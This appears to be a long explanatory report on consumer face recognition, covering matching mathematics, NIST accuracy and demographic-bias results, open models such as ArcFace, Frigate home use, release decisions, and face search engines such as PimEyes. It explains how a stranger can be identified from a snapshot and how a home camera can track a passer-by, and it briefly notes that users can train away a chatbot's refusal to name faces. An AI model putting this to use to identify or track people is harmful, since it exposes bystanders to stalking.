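# Face Recognition in the Hands of Individuals and Businesses

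## How face recognition works and which parts are now cheap

Face recognition software scores how similar two photographed faces are. People use it to check whether two photos show the same person or to identify a stranger. For decades its main users were governments and a few large companies. Border agencies compared travellers with their passport photos, police forces searched files of arrest photographs, and Facebook suggested whom to tag in a picture. Householders, shopkeepers, activists and stalkers can now use it too, through free models, cheap cameras and paid search websites.

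Suppose a man on a commuter train photographs a stranger sitting opposite him. He crops the picture to her face and uploads it to a face search engine, a website that returns web pages showing similar faces. One result is her employer's staff page, which has her name under a portrait. In perhaps a minute, he has learned who she is and where she works without her knowing. His search depended on several things, some much harder to obtain than others.

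### From photograph to match

The software first finds the face in the picture (detection), then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions (alignment). A neural network trained on a large set of labelled faces then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them, that is similar for two photos of one person and different for photos of two people. Lawmakers and journalists often call this list a faceprint, and engineers call it a template. A template is not anonymous, even though its numbers look meaningless. It is invertible, meaning that someone who has it can work back towards a picture of the face (Liguori, 2026, *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*).

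To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, many systems use cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

If each embedding is an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated. The system reports a match when the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers also choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading any of these scores as a probability, so a score of 92 does not mean a 92% chance that the two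 faces belong to the same person.

The same comparison is used for two different tasks. Verification (one-to-one) checks whether two faces belong to the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification (one-to-many), which the man on the train was doing, searches a gallery to find whose face it is. A gallery is a stored set of embeddings with names or web links attached.

Either job can produce a false match, which reports two different people as the same person, or a missed match, which fails to connect two photos of the same person. With the same algorithm and photos, raising the threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets the threshold has to choose which mistake to make more often. A phone maker would rather have the owner try twice than let a stranger in. Someone who can spend an evening looking through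 possible matches will accept many wrong faces to avoid missing the right one.

A better algorithm makes that choice easier. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 scored the pair so low that any threshold accepting it would also have accepted 48% of pairs of different people, making the threshold unusable. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the same pair scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people reach.

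### False matches and storage as the gallery grows

One in a million is the default false match rate in NIST's one-to-one tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, and Apple claims about the same for the Face ID lock on its phones. For a single comparison that is very safe. Identification, however, repeats the comparison for every face in the gallery. If the person in the photo is not in the gallery at all, then

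$$\text{expected false matches per search} = N \times \text{FMR}$$

where *N* is the number of faces in the gallery and FMR is the false match rate of one comparison. Storage grows in the same proportion. With 512 numbers of four bytes each, a face takes 2,048 bytes.

| Gallery | Faces | Expected false matches per search, at one in a million | Storage for the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 50 | 0.00005 | about 100 KB |
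| Casino watchlist | 500 | 0.0005 | about 1 MB |
| Large city | 1 million | 1 | about 2 GB |
| Web | 1 billion | 1,000 | about 2 TB |

A household camera at this rate would misname one stranger in 20,000. The casino row is Grother's own example. A watchlist (a gallery of people a business wants to be alerted to) with 500 known cheats gives a false alarm for one visitor in 2,000. If 10,000 people walk in each day, the staff get five false alarms a day. If one real cheat turns up each week, that makes 35 false alarms for every correct alert.

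A web-sized search can still be useful, partly because the best algorithms can run at much stricter thresholds than one false match in a million, a rate at which any stranger would match a thousand wrong people. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains that NIST's one-to-many ranking compares algorithms at a setting where three searches in a thousand give a false alarm. With 12 million faces in the gallery, that is roughly one false match in four billion comparisons. At that rate, about one in four searches of a billion faces would give a false match, at least if the photos were as good as the ones NIST used.

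The other reason is that a search can work without a threshold. Grother distinguishes "lights out" systems, which act on a match automatically and so need a high threshold, from investigative ones, which return a fixed number of the most similar faces and let a person choose. In an investigative search, the thousand wrong people do little harm as long as the right one ranks first. But the search returns a list even when the person in the photo isn't in the gallery, and then the only safeguard is the searcher's judgment of whether the faces match. Liguori's summary of Grother's talk lists humans as worse than algorithms at this.

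The multiplication is also only a model. It assumes that a search consists of *N* separate comparisons, but NIST points out that some developers adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, or build a graph of the embeddings and search only a small part of it. For some of these systems, the false alarm rate stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. Deleting one person from such a graph may not be simple, which matters to anyone who asks a search company to remove their face.

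The embeddings of a million people fit on a phone, and those of a billion fit on one external hard drive. The photographs would take far more room.

### NIST's results, and why street images do worse

NIST runs the standard public test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the Japanese company NEC had the best error rate in early 2025 in the one-to-many test with mugshots of 12 million people. Its rate was 0.07%, meaning that about seven searches in 10,000 failed to bring up a person who was in the gallery. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place on the same gallery, and that its errors in matching visa photos with border photos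 had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives ranks but no error rates for the mugshots.

Face recognition has little room left to improve on high-quality photos such as mugshots, and progress is now in harder pictures. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk from the US vendor ROC, found that one-to-one accuracy on mugshots was largely unchanged over three years, while errors in matching visa photos to border photos had fallen by a factor of about 1.5.

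Mugshots are easy to match because the subject stands still, faces the camera and is well lit. Grother calls the range of conditions in which an algorithm should work its "capture envelope". For portraits, it allows the head to turn or nod by only about five degrees. The best software can now handle much larger angles. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with other snapshots of himself. A 2014 photo with his head turned 90 degrees returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Other snapshots failed, including one that did not return the portrait in the first 50 results.

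Tests on people who pass a camera without posing are a better guide to the results a private user will get. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) reran NIST's 2015 video tests with 31 newer algorithms from 11 developers. The table shows the share of people in the gallery whom each year's best algorithm missed.

| Scene | People in gallery | False matches allowed | Best of 2015 | Best of 2024 |
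|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes of video | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 in 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 in 600 minutes | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 in 7,995 minutes | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 in 2,883 minutes | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 in 699 minutes | 62% | 20% |

These are large gains, and the belief that face recognition fails on moving crowds reflects the 2015 results. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each allows a different number of false matches. The last row is probably the closest to the case of the man on the train. That test used footage of celebrities, often with their heads turned, and its gallery photos were uncontrolled, like photos on the web. Even with fewer than a thousand people to choose from, the best algorithm missed one in five. Unlike the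 test's gallery, a web gallery may hold dozens of pictures of the same person, which helps because only one of them has to match.

None of the six scenes is a doorstep, but doorbell recordings have the same problems that Hom and colleagues list: turned heads, few pixels on the face, motion blur, old cameras, and compression that discards detail to save bandwidth. Video partly compensates by offering many frames to choose from. A good enough lens reduces the effect of distance. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres but fell off sharply at 650.

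Poor images mostly cause missed matches, which gives some protection to bystanders (people whose faces a device scans although they neither own it nor signed up to it), but they can also cause false matches. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a different person, and that turning the head can raise both kinds of error at once. A camera that sends tiny, blurred faces to its matcher may therefore name the wrong visitor instead of naming nobody.

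### Who gets falsely matched

False match rates differ between demographic groups. In December 2019 NIST published tests of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images, and found higher false match rates for women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. Seven years later the pattern remains. Grother's 2026 talk gives figures for one commercial algorithm, made by Innovatrics in 2023, at one fixed threshold. It falsely matches two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, two Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200, and two Nigerian women over 65 once in 72.

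At those rates, if all 50 people in a household's gallery belong to the same group as the stranger at the door, the Polish household gets a false match for about 0.3% of strangers and the young Kenyan one for about 22%, with the same software at the same setting. A stricter threshold would lower both figures, but the software would fail to recognise more friends. False matches are also more likely among relatives. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse siblings who look alike, and children under 13, and both often appear on a family's camera.

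The one-to-many tests show the same pattern in a larger gallery, of about 350,000 people. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that two in a thousand searches of East European women gave a false alarm. At that setting, one algorithm gave false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often, or in about 40% of searches. Part of that gap arose because the gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a mistake. Per comparison, the false alarm rate was still roughly 60 times as high for East Asian women. For another algorithm in the same test, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

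So large gaps are avoidable, and a buyer can avoid the worst of them by reading the tables. NIST attributes the gaps to training data that lacks diversity and to developers not training for equal false match rates. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. The gaps appear even with good, frontal portraits, so better cameras would not close them. Camera quality matters more for missed matches, for example when a photo underexposes dark skin. NIST advises operators to test the system on site and set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false alarm rate. Householders and small shops seem unlikely to do this.

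### Camera, model, gallery and link

To identify a stranger, a person needs a camera, a model that computes face embeddings, a gallery that includes the stranger's face, and a link from the matching entry to a name or address.

Most people carry a phone that can take the picture, and a searcher can often use a screenshot from a dating profile or a video instead.

The model used to be the hard part, but anyone can now download one with open weights, meaning trained parameters that run on the user's own machine. It doesn't have to be the best in the world. In NIST's one-to-one test on border photos, the algorithm in 112th place missed only about 1% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, Biometric Update reports. That algorithm is commercial, so its result isn't evidence about the free models, but it does show how many developers can now do this well. Matching doesn't need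 special hardware either. In NIST's video test, each algorithm had to process a still image within 1.5 seconds and search a gallery of 10,000 within one second, on a single processor core with no graphics card.

How much work it takes to build a gallery depends on its size. Someone with a web browser can collect photos of fifty neighbours or a few hundred local police officers in an afternoon. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and corporate websites as places where an impostor could get another person's face, and anyone can photograph a face in public. For a gallery of the whole web, the computing is affordable: at NIST's limit of 1.5 seconds per image, a thousand processor cores would get through a billion faces in about 17 days. But it takes a company to find and download the pictures, from sites that often try to stop it, and then keep the collection up to date. Users can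 instead pay for searches on face search engines, of which Grother's slides name PimEyes, EyeMatch and Lenso. These searches are cheap, but few companies build the galleries behind them. The law therefore has only a few companies to regulate at this point, compared with an unknown number of people who have a copy of a model.

The link is the least reliable of the four. A gallery entry carries whatever information came with the photo, and Grother's examples range from "Bob on LinkedIn" to an unknown person seen in London on a certain date. The LinkedIn entry gives a name, an employer and probably a city, while from the London entry the searcher learns only that the same face appeared somewhere else. Finding a home address from a name takes one more lookup, which is easy in the United States, where people-search sites sell addresses, and harder in countries that restrict such records. The man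 could identify the woman on the train because her employer had printed her name under her portrait. If her only picture online had been in the background of someone else's holiday album, he would have found the photo but not her name.

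## Open face recognition models and the decisions to release or withhold them

The models that anyone can now download descend from FaceNet, which three Google researchers described in 2015. They trained it on about 200 million photographs of 8 million people. Each training step compared two photographs of one person with one of somebody else, then adjusted the network to bring the two matching embeddings closer together and push the third away. Google kept the photographs and the trained network private but published the method, and other programmers used it to train their own networks on smaller public collections of faces.

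In 2017 the programmer Davis King added a face recognition model to dlib, his free software library, and placed the weights in the public domain. King reported 99.38% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the usual test at the time, in which software decides whether two web photos show the same person. FaceNet had scored 99.63%.

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) explains that most of FaceNet's trios were too easy to teach the network much, so developers had to search for hard ones. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) avoided this search in *ArcFace* and released the cleaned training photos, code, trained models and training logs needed to repeat their work. InsightFace, Guo's open-source project, still distributes ArcFace models.

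### How ArcFace's margin works

ArcFace trains a network to identify which person in the training set each photo shows. During training, an extra final layer stores one direction, or "centre", for each person. The training software measures the angle between a photo's embedding and every centre, then adjusts the network and the centres to move the embedding towards the correct person's centre and away from the others. After training, the developers discard the extra layer. The remaining network can turn any face into an embedding, including the faces of people who were not in the training set.

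With an ordinary naming exercise, the software has almost nothing left to correct once the right centre is clearly the nearest, even if photos of the same person are still far apart. That is good enough for naming the 85,000 people in ArcFace's main training set, but not for comparing strangers. ArcFace makes the task harder by adding a fixed angle, the margin, to the angle between a photo and its own person's centre. For a photo of person *y*, the software tries to minimise this loss:

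$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ*ᵧ* is the angle to the correct person's centre, the θ*ⱼ* are the angles to the other people's centres, *m* is the margin and *s* is a scale factor that increases the differences between scores. Deng and colleagues set *s* to 64 and *m* to 0.5 radians, about 28.6°. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct person, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one.

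Suppose the training set holds only Anna and Beth, and a photo of Anna lies 50° from Anna's centre and 70° from Beth's. Beth's score is 64 × cos 70°, or 21.9.

| Photo's angle to Anna's centre | Margin | Anna's score | Probability given to Anna | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | none | 41.1 | almost 1 | 0.000000004 |
| 50° | 28.6° | 12.6 | about 1 in 11,000 | 9.3 |
| 30° | 28.6° | 33.3 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

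Without the margin, the network already identifies the photo as Anna with near certainty, so training would leave the photo where it is. With the margin, 50° counts as 78.6°, which is further than Beth's 70°, so training pulls the photo hard towards Anna's centre. The pull fades only when the photo is well within 41.4° of that centre (70° minus the margin), and by 30° it is almost gone.

In one experiment by Deng and colleagues, a network trained with a margin produced embeddings of LFW photos that were on average 28° from the center of the same person's embeddings, compared with 34° for a network trained without one. The margin is used only during training, and users then compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

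### How good the free models are

ArcFace scored 99.83% on LFW, where individual people score about 97%. A harder test, IJB-C, uses photographs and video frames of 3,531 people, many of them badly lit or turned away from the camera. The table shows the share of matching pairs that each model accepts at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Deng and colleagues reported the ArcFace figure for their own model. The last figure comes from *LVFace* (2025), by You, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, and Kim and colleagues collected the others.

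| Model | Year | Training photos | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 2018 | 5.8 million | 95.6% |
| AdaFace | 2022 | 12 million | 97.66% |
| UniTSFace | 2023 | 42 million | 97.99% |
| KP-RPE | 2024 | 12 million | 97.82% |
| LVFace | 2025 | 42 million | 98.06% |

Missed matches fell from 4.4% to 1.9% in seven years, partly because training sets grew. Kim and colleagues find that the gains from larger sets level off at around 42 million photos or 2 million people.

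A false match rate of one in 10,000 is a hundred times looser than NIST's default of one in a million. With a household gallery of 50 people, a system using that rate would misname about one stranger in 200. At NIST's default, the versions of LVFace that You and colleagues trained on 17 million photos missed about 10% of matching pairs.

The best commercial systems are still slightly ahead. Kim and colleagues compared vendors' results in NIST's one-to-one test with those of an academic network trained on the same 42 million web photos as LVFace. The top entries came from industry, but the academic network was close behind. InsightFace sells closed models that it describes as more accurate than its open ones.

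Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, made a more recent comparison in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*. He tested a commercial system used in forensic casework against seven open models, using images of 4,991 computer-generated people. He scored them on Cllr, which penalises evidence that points the wrong way or overstates its strength (0 is perfect, lower is better). On degraded security-camera stills, the best open model, KP-RPE, scored 0.115 and the commercial system 0.127. On simulated video, the commercial system led by 0.347 to 0.362, and both missed about 44% of matching pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Someone with a free model can therefore get roughly the performance that one forensic laboratory gets from its commercial product, though NIST's current leaders might do better.

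Surveillance footage remains hard for open models. On IJB-S, a test that compares such footage with good portraits, the best of them rank the right person first about 73% of the time. In another version of the test, Kim and colleagues added 10,000 strangers to a gallery of 202 people, and the rate at which the right person ranked first fell from 62% to 48%.

### Training photos that outlived their withdrawal

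ArcFace's training photos came from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers published in 2016. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it held about 10 million web pictures of 100,000 people and was meant to contain only celebrities, but it also included people who simply have to maintain an online presence. Microsoft took it down in June 2019 and told the Financial Times that the research challenge was over. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that a group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version, which it had supplied as training data for a competition that year.

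Other copies circulated too. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that people were still downloading the set from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Peng and colleagues studied three withdrawn image collections, including this one, and found that researchers had used them hundreds of times in published papers in the months after withdrawal.

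There is some evidence on the other side. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, while an earlier study had found 21. But the count relied on web searches for the dataset's name, which could easily miss projects using a renamed version such as MS1MV2, the cleaned set used to train ArcFace. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists MS1MV2 as still available from its makers, although Microsoft's original is not.

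WebFace260M, a later collection of 260 million photos of 4 million people, is also unavailable from its makers, according to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who warn that such sets often remain in use because others redistribute them. ByteDance trained LVFace on a cleaned subset of 42 million photos. *TransFIRA+* (November 2026) still used a subset of 12 million, while acknowledging that nobody had asked the people in it for consent.

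Withdrawing a dataset of face photos can slow newcomers who follow the rules. Leading computer vision conferences caution authors against using retracted data, and a careful company may avoid it. Withdrawal doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded a trained model, because running the model doesn't require the photos.

Synthetic faces could let developers do without such collections. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared 25 synthetic training sets, and the best, VariFace, gave an average accuracy of 95.67% on five standard tests. CASIA-WebFace, a 2014 set of half a million real photos, gave 94.70%. But VariFace's makers have not released it, and the best public synthetic set, Vec2Face, gave 93.52%. CASIA-WebFace is also a weak baseline, since a model trained on 4 million real WebFace photos averaged 97.28% in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face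 Recognition* (2025).

Many synthetic sets also depend on the photos they are meant to replace. Arc2Face, one of the stronger generators, was trained on 42 million real images. DigiFace starts from 511 three-dimensional head scans instead, but a model trained on it reached only 83.45% accuracy in Kim and colleagues' comparison. So far, models trained without scraped photos have been noticeably less accurate.

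### What a non-commercial licence stops

InsightFace publishes its code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. But it releases its trained models for non-commercial research only, even the ones its software downloads automatically. The company's web page *Enterprise Face & Person AI* is inconsistent about the terms, advertising a free tier for "research and non-commercial projects" but then limiting the models to non-commercial academic research.

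A householder who uses such a model to recognise the postman is doing neither commercial work nor research, so the stricter wording does not permit it. InsightFace may not be able to enforce that restriction, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The question will rarely come up, since InsightFace cannot see how a model is used on a home computer and has little to gain from suing a hobbyist.

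The clause matters more to people who want to sell something. UniFace, a free face analysis toolkit, sorts its models by licence and warns users not to include six InsightFace files in commercial products. In a forum post, *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, the developer of an unreleased image generator asks for permission because one component depends on InsightFace's models. A shop that used those models to scan its customers would need permission too. Such terms do not always stop companies from obtaining restricted material, though. *An Ethical Highlighter* notes that companies obtained MegaFace, another face dataset, even though 69% of its images carried licences that ruled out commercial use.

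InsightFace sells the permission that the clause withholds, and its *Face Recognition Model Licensing* lists "large-scale face search and retrieval" among the uses it will license. The clause was not written to protect the people whose faces the software scans, and a stranger whose face ends up in someone's gallery has no rights under this contract. A developer who objects to the terms can also choose dlib's model, which comes with no terms.

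### Frigate: face recognition on a home computer

Frigate is free, open-source software that records and analyses video from home cameras. Its developers introduced a new ArcFace model in March 2025, and users can now choose between two face recognition models. According to Frigate's documentation, the small model is a FaceNet model that runs on an ordinary processor, and the large model is an ArcFace model that needs a graphics chip or similar hardware. Frigate downloads the models once and can then work without an internet connection.

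Frigate's face recognition is off by default. To use it, the user uploads a few clear, front-facing photos of each person and labels them with that person's name. When someone comes into view, Frigate looks for a face, computes embeddings over multiple frames and compares them with its library. It gives larger, closer faces more weight, so one bad frame rarely decides the match. If the results are consistent across frames and the score reaches a threshold (0.9 by default), the name appears in the recording and in the alert on the user's phone.

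Every face that Frigate tries to recognise also appears in a list of recent attempts, where the owner can assign it to a new person. This improves the library, but it also lets the owner add a regular passer-by without knowing who she is. He can label her "woman with the grey dog", and Frigate can then report each time she walks past. Frigate does not search the web, so it cannot supply a stranger's name unless the owner already has it. But he could upload photos of his neighbours from a local club's website, and no company would see or block them.

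Mistakes are likely with small or grey faces. Frigate ignores faces smaller than 750 pixels by default, but Grother showed that a face of 32 by 24 pixels, or 768 in total, could score highly against the wrong person. Frigate lowers the score of blurry faces and combines many frames, which should catch some of these errors. Its documentation warns that faces in infrared images, which many cameras record at night, are more easily confused with those of other people. It gives the example of a delivery driver whom the system keeps misidentifying as the owner. The owner cannot tell Frigate that the driver is somebody else, and can only improve the photos of himself.

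### What Google and Facebook held back

Google could have offered face search to the public long before free models were good. Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, said at a conference in 2011 that Google had built the technology and withheld it. He said he knew of nothing else the company had built and then decided to stop, and that he was worried about combining face recognition with mobile tracking. Google's researchers still published work on the underlying science, including FaceNet in 2015.

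Facebook went further and shut down a system already in use. In November 2021 it announced that it would stop recognising people in photos and videos and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of its daily users had opted in to the feature. The company cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It kept the underlying software, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again to catch scam adverts that misuse celebrities' faces. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, found that the app contains inactive face recognition models that correspond to openly published designs.

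Nobody can count the searches that these decisions prevented. The decisions probably mattered more than any decision about a model would have, because Google had an index of the web's pictures and Facebook had a gallery of named faces, both of which are hard to get. A face search button on Google's home page would have let anyone with a phone find strangers' names. The counter-argument is that restraint by large companies left the market to small ones with less to lose, and paid face search sites did eventually appear. But those sites had to collect their own pictures, and they reach far fewer people than Google would have.

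### Whether one more open model matters

Developers who release a model often argue that it does little harm because similar models are already available. The relevant measure is the added risk, or how much more harm people can do with the new model than with the old ones.

For an ordinary new model this is small. A man with 10,000 photos from local races might want to find one woman who appears in three of them. If the IJB-C results held for his photos, and a miss in one photo didn't make a miss in another more likely, ArcFace would miss all three about once in 12,000 attempts and LVFace about once in 140,000. He would almost certainly find her with either model, along with roughly one wrong person. Real snapshots would produce more misses, but his search would still depend mainly on having the photos.

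Even if free face models were banned, people could adapt general image models to recognize faces. Kim and colleagues took a small version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to relate pictures to text, and trained it further on photos of just 1,000 people. It averaged 90.75% on five face recognition tests, compared with 69.96% for a similar network trained from scratch on the same people. Training a dedicated model isn't very expensive either. Deng and colleagues could process 800 photos a second on eight gaming graphics cards. At that speed, a run that processed as many photos as their main one would take about 32 hours, though with a smaller network.

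The weakness of the added-risk argument is that every developer can use it. Each release adds to the baseline against which the next is judged, so the early releases, which the argument excuses least, made the later ones easy to defend. If all the leading groups had withheld their models in 2018, private users might have had only clearly worse software for some years. But that would have required an agreement between universities and companies in several countries, and dlib had already been released. A single group that withholds its model today gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm.

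Some releases would still add risk. An open model that did much better on small, blurred or turned-away faces would remove some of the protection that poor images give bystanders everywhere at once. Packaging may matter more than accuracy, because ArcFace's weights are useless to most people until someone builds a program like Frigate around them. A finished tool that collects profile photos and searches them would therefore add more risk than a model that scored one point higher on the IJB-C benchmark.

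Openness clearly benefits research, and Geradts's work shows how it also helps auditing. He ran six open models on two collections of real faces with known identities, and found that the false match rate for White faces was only 0.13 to 0.17 times the average. He also found that the newest model, though the most accurate on stills, had the largest differences between groups on video. He did not run the commercial system on those two collections. Auditing doesn't strictly require open weights, since NIST tests closed systems, but open weights let any researcher check a model on the images that matter to a particular user.

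Open models also let people process video on their own devices. A Frigate user doesn't have to send recordings of his family to a company, which could lose them, hand them to the police or change its terms. Bystanders benefit less. Software still scans their faces without their agreement, and they can't ask a company to delete the data. They would have to ask the neighbour who runs the software, and he may not admit to using it.

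A company can reverse a decision to withhold, as Meta did, but a developer cannot take back a release. InsightFace's models already circulate in other people's repackaged versions, such as *face detect gguf*, which users install through a separate program. If a model turned out to confuse some group of women far too often, its developer could publish a better one but could not make anyone install it. Similarly, the maker of an open-weight chatbot cannot restore a refusal to name faces after a user has trained it away. A developer who is unsure therefore has a reason to wait only if the new model can do something that the free ones cannot. Waiting makes little difference for another model that recognises clear portraits, but it could matter a great deal for the first free model that reliably recognises a blurred face across a street.

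## PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone

A free model needs a gallery that includes a stranger's face to identify her. PimEyes sells access to such a gallery. Anyone can upload a photo and see similar faces from across the web, with links to the pages where they appear. Two programmers were building the search engine in Poland in 2017, according to The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022). Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic, bought it in December 2021 through a company he registered in Dubai. He said PimEyes had tens of thousands of subscribers by the following spring.

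### From crawl to link

PimEyes does most of its processing before anyone searches. Its crawler, a program that moves from page to page across the web, looks for pictures that contain faces. The software computes a template for each face and stores it with the web address where the picture appeared. When a user uploads a photo, the software compares it with the stored templates and displays the closest matches. The company advertises results in under five seconds.

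Gobronidze describes the index as a kind of card catalogue. He told the Times that PimEyes stores neither photos nor individual face templates, only web addresses associated with the facial features found there. This distinction makes little difference to the person in the picture, because software can compare a new face with old ones only if it has stored measurements of the old ones, and those measurements amount to a template.

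PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises more than 10 billion images and 50 million index updates a day. *Face Recognition for the Masses* earlier reported over 900 million faces. A search of 10 billion faces would return two or three wrong people even at the strict setting in NIST's mugshot test.

### From link to name

PimEyes results give the site where an image was found but no personal data about the person (Pressman, 2021, *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up*). To find a name, the user has to open the link and read the page. A staff directory or a news caption usually gives a full name. A wedding photographer's blog may give only the couple's first names, but it also gives a date and a place, which narrow the search.

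If the best result has no caption, the user can search again with that picture, which may be sharper than the original snapshot. PimEyes accepts up to five photos in one search.

Whether a face search engine covers social media matters a good deal, because a profile often has a name at the top. The Times found that PimEyes left out social media sites, although *Face Recognition for the Masses* notes that pictures from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube had turned up in its results. Some rivals search social media openly.

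### Prices and rivals

A PimEyes subscription with up to 75 searches a day costs users in Germany €32.90 a month (Koever, 2026, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*). Someone who used the whole allowance would pay less than two cents per search. The subscription also includes ten alerts, which notify the user when a new picture of a chosen face appears online. The most expensive plan has unlimited searches and 500 alerts.

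The table compares PimEyes with four rivals. The prices for Lenso.ai and EyeMatch, and the one-off price for PimEyes, come from *What is face search?*, a comparison that Lenso publishes to promote its own service.

| Service | Cheapest paid access | Free searches |
|---|---|---|
| PimEyes | $14.99 for one page of results, or €32.90 a month | 10, without links |
| Lenso.ai | $19.99 a month | 15, without links |
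| EyeMatch | $20.99 a month | Unlimited, without links |
| FaceSearch | $5 a week for 5 ordinary searches | 2, top results only |
| FaceCheck.ID | Credits | Yes, with fewer images |

FaceCheck.ID markets itself as a way to check up on other people. Its *Reverse Image Search* page lists social media, news sites, videos, mugshots and sex offender registers among its sources, and suggests using the site to expose romance scammers. The site sorts results by score, calling 90 to 100 a "Certain Match" and 83 to 89 a "Confident Match". The page warns that many unrelated people look alike and that nobody should rely on a face search alone. That warning is sound, but the label "Certain Match" is misleading because a similarity score is not a probability. A false match can also do more damage here than on most sites, because the matched photo may come from a sex offender register.

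FaceSearch, a newer service, lists almost the same sources. Its *Find where your face appears online* presents the service as a tool for finding pictures of oneself, but the heading above the upload box is "Find a face from one photo".

It can be hard to find out who runs these sites. Silverman (2025) sent a questionnaire to nine of them for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*. Three answered it, including PimEyes, and a fourth replied by email. Some would not say who owned them, and one operated from Iran. A person who wants her face removed from all nine would have to send it to several companies she knows nothing about.

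### How accurate PimEyes is

In 2022 the Times used PimEyes to search for a dozen of its journalists, with their consent. PimEyes found photos of all of them, including some they had never seen. It worked even when the uploaded picture showed the person in sunglasses or a mask, or turned away from the camera. It found one foreign correspondent in the blurry background of someone else's photo, taken at a Greek airport. Most of the matches were correct, but the wrong matches for women often came from pornography sites.

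Unlike a stranger running the search, the journalists could tell which pictures really showed them. But the Times did not report how many matches were wrong, and it could not count the pictures that PimEyes missed. Journalists probably also have more photos online than most people. The trial is good evidence that a poor snapshot can be enough to find someone with a public life, but weaker evidence about a person who appears online only once or twice.

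In April 2023, staff of the county prosecutor in Chicago tested whether PimEyes was blocking Illinois residents, as it claimed. They searched for three local public figures and one private citizen and got results for all four, according to the Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024). They did not measure PimEyes's error rate.

PimEyes' home page advertises 99.5% accuracy in one place and 98% in another, without defining either. The figures are of little help without a definition, because a search engine could find 98% of a person's pictures and still return many more pictures of other people.

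### Rules that PimEyes could enforce

PimEyes forbids its users to search for other people. In a letter to Gobronidze, US Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) quoted terms under which any search for another person is "strictly prohibited", and asked how the company enforces them. In 2022 the Times found that users only had to tick a box. Gobronidze said that the company would bar someone whose activity was "beyond anything logical", such as more than 1,000 searches in a day.

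The company's subscription plans are hard to reconcile with the rule, since nobody searching for a single face would need 500 alerts. On its home page, the company recommends the service to private investigators and security teams with large volumes of searches. Gobronidze also told the Times that he approved of investigative journalists using it, and of people who had used it to identify rioters at the US Capitol.

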